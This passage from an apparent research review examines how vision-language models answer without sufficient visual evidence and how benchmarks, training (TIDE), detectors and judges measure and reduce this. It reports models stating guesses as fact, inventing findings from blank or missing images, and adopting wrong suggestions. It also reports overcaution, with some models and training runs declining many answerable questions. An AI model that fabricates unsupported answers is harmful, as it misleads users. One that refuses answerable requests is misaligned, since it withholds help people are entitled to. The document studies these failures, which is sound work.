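
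Showing one of the two actions instead of neither made every model abstain less often. The abstention rate fell by 19 to 75 percentage points for the open models, except LLaVA-OneVision-2, which almost never abstained even when neither was shown. Qwen3-VL-32B had the largest drop, from 86% to 11%. The rate fell by only 4 to 9 points for the three closed models.

A frame showing only one of the actions can't establish their order, but adding such a frame often led open models to answer a question they had otherwise left unanswered. Feng and colleagues conclude that these models answer when the frames are relevant to the question, even if the frames don't contain enough information to answer it. The diving clips fit this pattern, because Qwen3-VL-8B reported the entry more often as the clips showed more of the dive.

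Some of these answers are more reasonable than the scoring suggests. In 258 of the inputs that show one action, the first frame already shows the result of the other. In one of them, a green puzzle piece is on the table before anyone places the red one, and Qwen3.8-27B reasoned that someone must have placed the green piece first. That answer is defensible on a less strict reading of the question, but the question asks what happened within the recorded segment, and the green piece may have been on the table all along. Even with these inputs excluded, abstention fell by 8 to 71 points for the open models other than LLaVA-OneVision-2, and by 2 to 6 points for the closed ones.

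Models often gave an order for two actions even when they correctly reported that one was missing. In separate queries, the researchers asked six models, with thinking off, whether the frames established each action. On inputs where the models correctly reported that only one action was shown, five of the six still gave an order 69% to 100% of the time, and Gemma 4 did so 43% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B with thinking also contradicted itself within a single response, writing that no frame showed the second action and then answering that the first action came first.

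Thinking usually made the two kinds of answer more consistent. When Qwen3-VL-32B correctly reported that only one action was shown, it still gave an order for the two actions 98% of the time without thinking and 42% with it. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rate fell from 69% to 13%. Without thinking, Qwen3-VL-32B abstained less often than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B when the frames showed only one action (7% compared with 23%) but more often when they showed both (24% compared with 10%), so a larger model was not always more careful.

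The unsupported answers were right more often than chance. To rule out a preference for one answer letter, the researchers looked at cases where a model chose the same action after they swapped the letters. In these cases, 13 open models gave the true order 58% to 84% of the time, but were close to chance without any images. The frames therefore hint at the order without establishing it. A benchmark without an "unclear" option would count these answers as evidence that the model understood the video.

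Adding the two decisive frames usually let a model that had abstained give the correct order. But each question in *EvOrderBench* is a fresh query, so a wrong answer to one set of frames can't affect the answer to the next. In continuous use, a model's earlier statements may remain in the text it works from. *DIQ-H* (2025) tests whether errors persist after a degraded frame has passed. If they do, a moment of blur in live video could affect answers about later frames that are clear.

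### Scenes that contain clues but not the answer

*EvOrderBench* counts any answer without sufficient evidence as an error, even a cautious guess. ClueProbe, a benchmark from *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives credit for guesses with some support. ClueProbe has 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips with a median length of 31 seconds. Some clips show household activities, and the others come from head-mounted cameras.

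The researchers divided the questions into three groups. For 661 of them, the video shows the answer. For another 429, it contains only a clue. For example, a clip may show only the neck of an instrument, with strings under the player's fingers, which narrows the answer to a guitar, a bass or a ukulele. For the other 631, such as a question about the hair color of the person wearing the camera, the video contains no useful clue.

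A judge model first classifies each response as a definite answer, a guess or a refusal, then checks whether any answer or guess is correct. For the instrument, "probably a guitar" gets full credit, but "a guitar" does not because it presents a guess as a fact, though the researchers record separately that its content fits the clue. A refusal gets no credit either, because it leaves out something useful that the video supports. A response that suggests a guitar with a caveat that the video is inconclusive counts as a guess.

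The researchers asked each question with two prompts. The plain prompt requested a brief answer based only on the video. The other explicitly gave the model three options: answer directly, guess or refuse. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Plain prompt: suitable guess when there is a clue | Plain prompt: refusal when there is no clue | Three choices: suitable guess when there is a clue | Three choices: refusal despite a clue | Three choices: refusal when there is no clue |
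|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 3.3% | 47.9% | 49.8% | 19.6% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.1% | 39.4% | 24.3% | 34.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.6% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 23.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0% | 10.6% | 1.6% | 51.3% | 86.8% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 59.7% | 87.8% |

With the plain prompt, the ten models gave an answer that fitted the clue on 77% of the questions with clues, but they almost always stated it as fact. When offered the three choices, the models refused far more often, including on questions with useful clues. GPT-6.1 Terra was the only model to make a suitable guess on about half of those questions.

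The scoring doesn't separate guesses based on the clue from guesses based on common sense. Without the video, the models still gave a fitting answer to 48% of these questions on average. A model could therefore get some credit by giving the most common answer with "probably" added. Including the video did raise the share of fitting answers by 29 points.

### Changing the question or the video

Zhang and colleagues tested whether responses follow the question or the video by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They first asked questions that the video could answer and suggested an answer, such as "Is it an accordion?" With the video, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 95% of the correct suggestions and 6% of the wrong ones. Without it, the model accepted 50% of the correct suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones. The model was therefore using the video to check the suggestions.

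Wrong suggestions influenced the models more when the video did not show the answer. With the plain prompt, three open models adopted an unsupported suggestion 19% to 73% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 11% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Telling the models that the video clearly showed the answer, without suggesting one, had less effect than a specific suggestion and barely reduced refusals.

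Next, the researchers kept the question fixed and changed the video. When asked which instrument someone was playing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "guitar" whether it was given the original clip, a blank clip, an unrelated clip or no clip. Only the original clip provides any visual support for this answer. The model refused to answer 2.5% of the 200 questions in this test when given a blank clip and 20% when given an unrelated one.

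GPT-6.1 Terra detected blank and unrelated clips more often, refusing to answer 73% of the time for blank clips and 59% for unrelated ones with the plain prompt. But it refused only 40% of a separate group of questions that could not be answered from ordinary clips. A test that uses only blank videos can therefore overestimate how well a model detects missing information in normal footage.

These tests also show that relevant but insufficient evidence can do more harm than no evidence, though it can also make a model more likely to refuse. When the prompt offered refusal as an option, three open models refused every unanswerable question without a video, but only 36% to 85% of the same questions with one. With the plain prompt, however, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 48% of the unanswerable questions with the video and only 5% without it.

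Seven of the eight open models refused unanswerable questions least often when the answer lay before the clip began or after it ended. With the three-choice prompt, InternVL3.5-8B refused 14% of these questions, compared with 25% when the target was hidden or outside the frame and 56% when it was too small or blurred. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 85% and 92% of the questions about what came before or after the clip, about the same as for hidden objects, so models can learn to recognize where a clip begins and ends.

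Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training could teach a model to guess. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 546 questions, from clips outside the benchmark. The training differed only in the target responses to the 147 questions with clues, which were hedged guesses that named the clue for one copy and refusals for the other.

With the three-choice prompt, the first copy made suitable guesses on 40% of the benchmark questions with clues, up from 1.6%, and refused about as many unanswerable questions as before. The copy trained to refuse did so for 92% of the questions with clues and 16% of those that the video answered. Training the model to guess also lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by about six points, because it hedged some answers that the video made clear. When the video could not answer the question, the model became more likely to adopt a wrong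 suggestion (39% of the time, up from 28%). But it usually marked the suggestion as a guess, and the share that it stated as fact fell from 23% to 5%.

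## Why models fill in what is missing, and what makes them decline

Training on different target responses changed how the two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B handled incomplete evidence. Ahmed and colleagues also attribute mirages to training. They argue that a model can do well in training while ignoring the image, and that it never learns what to do when the image is missing or wrong. They test this explanation with a training method called TIDE.

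### What ignoring the image costs in training

Training adjusts a model so that it gives the correct answer a high probability. If *m*(*a*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *a*, the standard loss on an example with that answer is −log *m*(*a*), and training lowers the average over all examples. Suppose the answers to question *q* about image *v* follow the distribution *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*), shortened here to *p*(*a*). The expected loss is then

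−Σ *p*(*a*) log *m*(*a*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) ÷ *m*(*a*)].

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains even with the image, and no model can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The lowest possible average loss is therefore the conditional entropy.

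A model that ignores the image can at best match *p*(*a* | *q*), the distribution of answers to the question across all images. By the same argument, its lowest possible loss is *H*(*A* | *Q*). The difference between the two is the cost of ignoring the image:

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

This is the conditional mutual information, or how much the image adds about the answer beyond what the question already gives.

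Suppose a training set pairs the question "What color is the banana?" with 100 photos, of which 90 clearly show a yellow banana and 10 a green one. A model that uses the photos can give the right color a probability of 1, for a loss of 0. The best a model can do without using them is to give yellow a probability of 0.9 and green 0.1 every time. With natural logarithms, its average loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325. The loss would be 0.693 if half the bananas were green, but only 0.056 if one in a hundred were. When answers are predictable, ignoring the photos adds almost nothing to the loss, even though every photo shows the right answer.

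The proof compares the best each kind of model could do, not what a real model learns. Reading the image still lowers the loss whenever the image adds any information. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that training nevertheless favors ignoring the image, because the language model can already guess well from text, which leaves the visual part little to learn. This account is plausible, but the proof does not cover it.

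Ignoring the image also lowers accuracy much more on some benchmarks than on others. Ahmed and colleagues gave 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images. The images raised average accuracy by 77 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but by only one point on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM. Without images, the models answered 39% of the DocVQA questions and 80% of the MedXpertQA-MM ones.

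The models answered blindly more often where the image mattered less, which fits the theory, but this correlation nearly disappears within each question format. The format may explain the pattern instead, since MedXpertQA-MM is multiple choice, DocVQA is almost entirely open-ended, and a list of options may prompt a model to pick one.

### Inputs that training does not cover

A model that reads every valid image perfectly could still invent an answer about a black square, so ignoring the image can't be the whole explanation. If every training example has a valid image, the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to a blank or mismatched one. Two models that behave identically on valid images would therefore have the same loss, even if one declined every blank image and the other never did.

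What a model does with such inputs is an assumption. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images that its training data make likely for the question:

*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = ∫ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p̂*(*v* | *q*) d*v*,

where *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is how likely the model takes image *v* to be, given the question. If one kind of image is much likelier than the rest, the result is close to the answer for that image. A model asked about the banana without a photo would answer "yellow". Ahmed and colleagues add that images enter datasets because they show something noteworthy, which could explain why Gemini 3 Pro so often diagnosed disease from the medical images that Asadi and colleagues never sent.

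The formula does not require the model to form anything like a picture. If *p̂* matches the training data, the integral equals *p*(*a* | *q*), the distribution based on text alone. A model that internally constructs an image of a typical banana would then give the same answers as one that has only learned that "yellow" usually follows the question, so answers alone can't confirm the assumption.

Real training data also include some requests that can't be answered from the visual input. VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photos, contains unanswerable ones, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with missing images.

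The assumption extends naturally to partial inputs, where a model would average over complete images that fit both the question and the visible part. For the cropped café receipt, these would be receipts with a printed total. When more of the image is visible, the likely completions are more alike, so the model should fill in the rest more often. This fits Chen and colleagues' results for diving clips of different lengths. However, the TIDE experiments used blank and wrong images, so they don't test this extension.

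### What activations can predict

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether an answer given with an image was a mirage. The probes used the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer.

An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so the researchers used a proxy label. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not answer without the image. They left out ambiguous cases.

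The label therefore depends on what the model would do without the image, not on whether it used the image. If a model correctly identifies a banana as yellow from a photo, but would also guess "yellow" without the photo, its answer is labeled a mirage even though it is grounded in the image.

To keep the probes from relying on a question's topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question and kept cases where the rephrasing changed the label for the same image. Linear probes trained on these pairs predicted the label correctly 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the text of the responses was correct 45% to 67% of the time. The activations seem to contain some information beyond the wording of the responses, but sometimes not much. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the probe was correct 68.0% of the time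 and the text classifier 66.7%.

Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one case. But the label depends on the run without the image, so the input to these probes included part of the information that defines it.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model ignores the image and answers from the text. In the second, it forms false visual content internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues to the answer. If they are right, removing guessable questions from training data would reduce only the first kind.

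The benchmarks also differ in format, though, and a probe can predict a label without identifying what causes the behavior. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis. To test it, they would need to alter the activations and check whether the answers change. TIDE targets the response instead, so it could work on either kind.

### Training a model to decline

TIDE repeats each training question with four inputs and gives the model a target response for each:

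- a valid image, with the correct answer as the target;
- a blank image, with a target that says the image is blank;
- a same-domain wrong image, such as another chest X-ray, with a target that says it does not show what the question asks about;
- an other-domain wrong image, such as a street sign in place of an X-ray, with the same target.

Stage 1 trains only the module that connects the visual encoder to the language model. This training uses no answers, and makes the vector for each question more similar to the vector for the correct image than to the vectors for four wrong images. Stage 2 freezes this module and trains a small set of added weights in the language model on 12,000 examples, made from 3,000 questions with four inputs each.

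Ahmed and colleagues prove that adding a contrast between correct and wrong images to the standard loss can rule out models that ignore the image. But the proof uses the probability of the answer given each image, while stage 1 compares vectors. When the researchers trained with the version in the proof, mirages stayed near their original level. That version subtracts the answer's log probability for a blank image from every candidate's score, so the blank term cancels out and the contrast doesn't train the model's response to blank images.

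They compared several configurations, five of which they also had people check:

- the stock model, as its developer released it;
- grounding without the gate, which uses stage 1 alone;
- stage 2 only;
- both stages, in the intended order;
- reversed order, with stage 2 before stage 1.

The "gate" is an optional classifier that rejects an input if the vectors from stage 1 match poorly.

The researchers applied both stages to ten base models, three of them with more than one random seed, for 15 model-and-seed combinations. GPT-5.5 judged the responses to 1,000 new questions, each tested with four inputs. The mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell in every case, from 45.0–88.2% for the stock models to 2.9–18.1% after training. Earlier development had used 712 of the test questions or material related to them. On the other 288, the rates after training were 2.0–12.0%, so that overlap doesn't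 explain the improvement.

Increasing model size alone helped less. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the unmodified models' rate fell from 45.0% with 7 billion parameters to 28.1% with 72 billion, and TIDE lowered the larger model's rate to 10.1%.

Stage 2 seems to account for most of the reduction in the mirage rate. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, grounding without the gate raised the rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. On a separate set of development questions, the rate was 6.1% with stage 2 alone and 6.0% with both stages. With the order reversed, the model's mirage rate on the test was 51% to 58%, because running stage 1 last mostly stopped it from declining to answer when the image was wrong. However, the reversed order did better on five of the 15 combinations, including both Gemma-3-12B runs.

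These results support the claim about missing training examples more than the claim about ignoring the image. Even that support is indirect, because a model trained on such examples could learn to decline regardless of what caused its mirages.

### Which training examples matter

Ahmed and colleagues retrained stage 2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples. The table shows how often the model produced a mirage on each kind of invalid input and how often it failed to answer when the image was valid.

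| Training examples | All invalid inputs | Blank | Same-domain wrong | Other-domain wrong | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stock model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid only | 96.4% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and blank | 61.1% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and same-domain wrong | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and other-domain wrong | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
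| Valid and both wrong kinds | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 6.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Generic refusals | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Questions with false premises | 73.9% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% |

Training on valid images alone more than doubled the mirage rate, which is consistent with the theory. But these examples also taught the model to answer briefly, since the typical target was three tokens long. Instructing the stock model to answer directly, without any training, raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Much of the increase may therefore come from the answer format, which had a similar effect in tests by OpenAI and by Hong and colleagues. After both stages of TIDE, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

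Learning to decline isn't enough by itself, because the model learns when to decline from the particular inputs it trained on. In the generic-refusal run, the researchers replaced the blank and wrong images with unanswerable questions about valid images and kept the wording of the refusal. The model still produced mirages on 77.3% of invalid inputs. Questions with false premises, such as ones about an object not in the photo, had a similar result.

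Training a model to decline one kind of invalid input also didn't always make it decline others. Training on blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but left the mirage rate at 91.6% on wrong images, both those from the same domain and those from other domains. Training on same-domain wrong images worked well for other-domain ones but poorly for blank images. How the researchers chose the wrong images mattered less. Picking them at random from the training set gave an overall mirage rate of 5.8%, about the same as the structured choice.

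### The cost in false abstention

On the test questions, false abstention for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% over four seeds, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0%. The four runs used the same model, data and settings. The next table shows results for the three models trained more than once, on the 288 questions with no link to earlier development.

| Model and seed | Mirage rate | False abstention | Correct on valid images |
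|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 0 | 8.8% | 2.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 3 | 7.9% | 4.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 1 | 3.9% | 11.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 2 | 2.5% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, seed 0 | 7.4% | 3.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, seed 1 | 2.8% | 13.9% | 52.1% |
| InternVL3-8B, seed 0 | 7.9% | 4.5% | 52.1% |
| InternVL3-8B, seed 1 | 2.0% | 31.6% | 40.3% |

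For each model, the runs with fewer mirages also declined more valid questions (false abstention). This suggests that the runs differ mainly in how readily the model declines, not in how well it recognizes an invalid image. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on the development questions by making the first token of a refusal less likely. For the seed 2 run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. When they adjusted the seed 0 and seed 2 runs to the same rate of false abstention, the gap between their mirage rates shrank from 8.1 percentage points to at most 2.7.

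A developer can therefore choose a balance between mirages and false abstentions after training, and the right one depends on how common invalid images are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests to Qwen2.5-VL-7B have a blank or wrong image, split equally among the three kinds. At the average test rates, TIDE would reduce mirages from 45 to about 9 but raise false abstentions from about 257 to 1,465, which is roughly 34 more unnecessary refusals for each mirage prevented. That might be reasonable if a person reviews every refused X-ray, but not for an app that describes holiday photos.

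### From blank images to crops

Crops differ from blank or wrong images because a model has to compare the information needed to answer the question with what the image shows. Whether TIDE's training transfers to crops, covered objects or videos that stop early is mostly untested.

Of the three invalid inputs, the same-domain wrong image most resembles a cropped image, because it looks like the kind of image the question requires. TIDE also helped least with this input. Averaged over the four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TIDE reduced mirages from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on other-domain images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on same-domain images.

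A blur test is closer to testing partial input. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images more heavily, abstention rose from 22.2% to 74.8% with stage 2 only and from 29.2% to 63.0% with both stages. The training examples included no deliberately blurred images, so the models had generalized abstention to a new kind of damage. But a blurred image may still support the answer, so abstention rates alone don't show whether the models declined the right questions.

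TIDE transfers to new subjects. When the researchers left one of the ten domains out of stage 2 training, the mirage rate on that domain averaged 9.0%, versus 8.5% for a model trained with both stages on all ten. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. However, these tests still used blank and wrong images. On HallusionBench, TIDE made no clear difference.

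A better test for partial inputs would pair one cropped image with two questions, only one of which can be answered from the visible part. Given a receipt with the total cropped out, the model would have to answer a question about the coffees and decline to read the total. Training on such pairs might teach models to tell the two kinds of question apart. The uneven transfer between blank and wrong images suggests that cropped images may need their own training examples.

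### Detectors and prompts

A developer can put a detector in front of a model to reject invalid images without retraining the model. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TC-LIA, which uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors. At each layer of CLIP's visual encoder, TC-LIA finds the ten image patches that best match the question. Its score combines how similar these patches are to the question in the later layers, how much that similarity has grown since the earlier layers, and how well the whole image matches the question. If the score is too low, the vision-language model never receives the question.

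TC-LIA had a mirage rate of 7.5%, but Miah and colleagues divide by all inputs, including valid ones. Three quarters of their inputs were invalid, so the rate among invalid inputs alone, which is how TIDE's rate is calculated, is 7.5% × 4/3, or 10%. The two rates are still only roughly comparable because the tests used different questions and definitions of a mirage. Miah and colleagues also count any invalid input that passes the detector as a mirage, although the model might still decline it.

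TC-LIA correctly classified 83.5% of inputs as related, unrelated or blank. Of the 16.5% it got wrong, 7.5 points were mirages. The other 9 points were valid images it rejected, or unrelated and blank images it confused with each other. Even if all 9 points were rejected valid images, it would have rejected no more than 36% of valid images. The best result from adding other signals, including the model's own assessment of the image, was 88.4% accuracy with a 6.4% mirage rate. By the same calculation, that version rejected at most about 21% of valid images.

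A cropped image could easily pass such a detector, because TC-LIA measures whether an image is relevant to a question, not whether it contains enough to answer it. For videos, TC-LIA examines only the first sampled frame, so a video of a dive that cuts off in mid-air would get the same score as the complete video.

Ahmed and colleagues compared TIDE with other detectors and with prompts, using the development questions and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SigLIP, like CLIP, scores how well an image matches a text.

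| Method | Mirage rate | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stock model | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| TIDE, both stages (seed 2) | 6.0% | 29.2% |
| TIDE, with refusals made less likely | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| SigLIP detector | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 5.4% | 38.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Prompt to classify the image's support first | 0.8% | 71.4% |

The SigLIP detector was about as good as TIDE at this trade-off, but TIDE was more accurate on valid images. It got 45.4% right, compared with 38.4% for the stock model behind the SigLIP detector. Both methods lost correct answers, since the stock model got 55.2% right without a detector. The detector also benefits here from a stock model with relatively few mirages, because that model receives any invalid image the detector accepts. Across 13 comparable combinations, at equal false abstention, TIDE had a clearly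 lower mirage rate in nine and the detector in one.

Prompting requires no training, but in this test it led the model to decline questions it should have answered. The instruction to abstain reduced mirages about as much as TIDE did while causing more of these false abstentions. Asking the model to classify the image first nearly eliminated mirages, but the model then declined most answerable questions.

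### Training with contrasting crops

Some training methods use crops to teach a model where to look. In Vision-OPD, a "teacher" copy of the model receives a crop of the region that contains the answer, while a "student" copy receives the whole image. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. In *CV-OPD*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the student learns to find the evidence or just to produce the answer.

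Wang and colleagues hid the region needed for each answer in the visual search benchmark V*. With the region blacked out, Vision-OPD answered 43.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.4% for the base model, Qwen3.5-4B. With the region replaced by random noise, the scores were 48.7% and 42.9%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training had taught a shortcut. But V* has only 191 questions, so the differences amount to two questions and 11 questions. The base model also scored above 42% in both tests, so Vision-OPD's training does not account for most of the correct answers given without the evidence.

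Their own method, CV-OPD, adds a second teacher that sees an irrelevant crop of the same image. If *d*⁺ measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of the teacher with the right crop, and *d*⁻ how far they are from those of the teacher with the wrong crop, the added loss is

max(0, 0.1 + *d*⁺ − *d*⁻).

This pushes the student toward the relevant crop until the gap between the two distances reaches 0.1. CV-OPD averaged 78.2% accuracy on six benchmarks of fine visual detail, compared with 75.9% for Vision-OPD and 71.1% for the base model. Wang and colleagues also report that it relies more on the relevant region.

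CV-OPD improves how models use the evidence that is present, but it includes no examples in which the right response is to decline. The masked questions are scored only on accuracy, so a refusal counts as incorrect, just as a wrong guess does. TIDE's stage 1 also contrasts relevant with irrelevant images, but it did not make models decline by itself.

### Abstention in recent models

Ahmed and colleagues trained fairly small, open models. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, tested 12 models, several of them recent frontier systems, on decades of satellite data. The models could write code, process the data and view images. Every question allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer. This was correct for 12 of the 238 questions, because there were too few clear observations for the relevant period.

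Each model answered every question three times, giving 36 runs on the questions with insufficient evidence. The table also shows how often models declined two kinds of answerable question. Recognition questions ask what is on the ground or what happened there, such as whether a forest burned. Computable questions ask for quantities that can be calculated from the data with a formula.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Declined recognition questions | Declined computable questions |
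|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 33 of 36 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 | 42.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 of 36 | 32.0% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 33 of 36 | 39.7% | 46.8% |
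| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 of 36 | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ten of the 12 models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs. The three with perfect scores also declined between 30% and 43% of recognition runs, mostly after two or three tool calls and without viewing an image. Many of these questions were answerable. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

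Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol missed only one of the 36 cases and declined fewer than 5% of recognition runs. At least on this task, then, a model can detect insufficient evidence without often declining answerable questions. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite problem to GPT-6 Astra. It never declined an answerable question, but it gave a definite answer in 31 of the 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient.

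Twelve questions are too few to rank the models, and three attempts at the same question are not independent. The task also differs from noticing that a photo is cropped. Zhang and colleagues defined insufficient evidence by the number of observations and the amount of clear sky, which a model can often check by counting files and reading cloud cover data. A model shown a cropped receipt has no files to count and may not have an "insufficient evidence" option.

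## How an output is labelled grounded or hallucinated

The satellite tests included "insufficient evidence" among the permitted answers, so abstentions were easy to recognize. A free-text reply to a cropped receipt is harder to score because it may mix a correct reading, a sum, a guess and an invention, which a labeller has to tell apart. Labellers see different evidence and follow different rules from study to study, so two studies can report different hallucination rates for the same replies.

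### Fixed answer options

In the simplest method, the model picks from a list of answers and a program compares its choice with the key. Anyone can repeat the scoring, and it doesn't need a judge model, which could misread the answer. But the program checks only the choice, so if the model picks the right option and adds that a diver in the image is wearing a red cap, the score doesn't show whether the cap exists.

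Sethuraman and colleagues tested both fixed options and free text on the same 100 videos, each with an action cut out. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct sequence of actions from four options for 70% of the videos, but when it described the visible actions in a sentence, the judge accepted only 38% of its summaries. People scored 82% on the multiple-choice task and 78% on the summaries. Gemini's larger drop suggests that fixed options miss some hallucinations. The 32-point difference may overstate how many, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the choices right and the summaries had to pass a very strict rule.

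Fixed-option questions can also make a model seem to hallucinate more than it does in free text. Chen and colleagues asked yes/no questions that named the missing ending, and Tarsier2 often accepted endings that it rarely included in its own descriptions.

HaloQuest, a 2024 benchmark of questions designed to provoke hallucination, allowed free-text answers and used a language model to compare each one with a reference answer. This method checks the answer to the question, but it can miss invented details in the rest of the response.

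### A judge that reads only the response

For questions sent without images, Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and gave it only the text of each response. Their prompt defines the task in two slightly different ways. The first instruction is to look for a mention of not seeing an image, or for any uncertainty. The question that follows is narrower and covers only statements that the tested model can't see an image, didn't receive one or needs one to answer confidently. The last line, which defines the two verdicts, includes uncertainty again. The mirage rate is 100% minus the share of responses that the judge flags.

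The difference matters for hedged fabrications. Suppose a model receives no X-ray and replies, "This is probably pneumonia in the left lung." Under the narrower question, this is a mirage because the reply never mentions a missing image. Under the other two lines, it passes because "probably" expresses uncertainty, even though the model invented both the pneumonia and its location.

The text-only judge can also mislabel an accurate reply when the model receives the wrong image. Suppose software attaches a photo of a stop sign to a question about an X-ray, and the model replies, "The image shows a stop sign." The reply is accurate, but the judge labels it a mirage because it expresses no doubt.

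Ahmed and colleagues ran the same prompt with GPT-4o-mini as a text-only judge and compared its verdicts with those of a judge that knew what each image showed. The responses came from stock models that had been given the wrong images. In 154 cases, the model described the image it had received without mentioning the mismatch, and the text-only judge called 137 of these mirages. In another 447 cases, the model pointed out the mismatch, but the text-only judge still called 305 of them mirages. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes by the judge that knew the images. But the prompt makes errors by the text-only judge likely, because a model that replies "this is a street sign, not an X-ray" isn't missing an image and isn't uncertain.

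These errors can also make the improvement from training look larger. The stock models had mirage rates of 70.0% to 97.9% under the text-only judge, compared with 45.0% to 88.2% under the image-aware judge. After TIDE training, the two judges' ranges were almost identical, probably because the trained models declined in a set phrase, "I can't answer this question from this image," which even a text-only judge can recognize.

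### A judge that knows what the image showed

For each response, Ahmed and colleagues' image-aware judge receives the question, a caption of every image that the model saw, and a note on whether the image was valid, blank or wrong. It answers four yes/no questions, which the researchers call probes:

1. Does the response give a substantive answer?
2. Does it say that the image is blank, missing or unrelated, or that it can't answer from this image?
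3. Is it about what the image actually shows? (This applies only to wrong images.)
4. Does it describe the subject of the question as if it were present?

If *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ stand for "yes" to the last three probes, the rule for blank and wrong images is

mirage = *p*₄ or not (*p*₂ or *p*₃).

The reply about the stop sign passes because of the third probe. "The image is blank, but the lungs look clear" counts as a mirage because the fourth probe overrides the second. The first probe doesn't affect the verdict. A garbled reply counts as a mirage by default, since it neither acknowledges the problem nor describes the image.

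When the image is valid, the judge can label a response only as answered, hedged or abstained. The cropped receipt is the right photo, so an invented total would count as "answered". The rule therefore needs changes before it can detect hallucinations about partial inputs.

Qwen3-VL-32B wrote each caption as a single phrase of up to twelve words, naming the kind of image and its main subject, without any findings or transcribed text. One of the researchers checked 300 of the captions against the images. To test whether relying on captions changed the verdicts, the team also gave the judge the images for 12,000 responses to blank and wrong images.

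| Input | Same verdict with captions and images | Mirage rate with captions | Mirage rate with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 99.8% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
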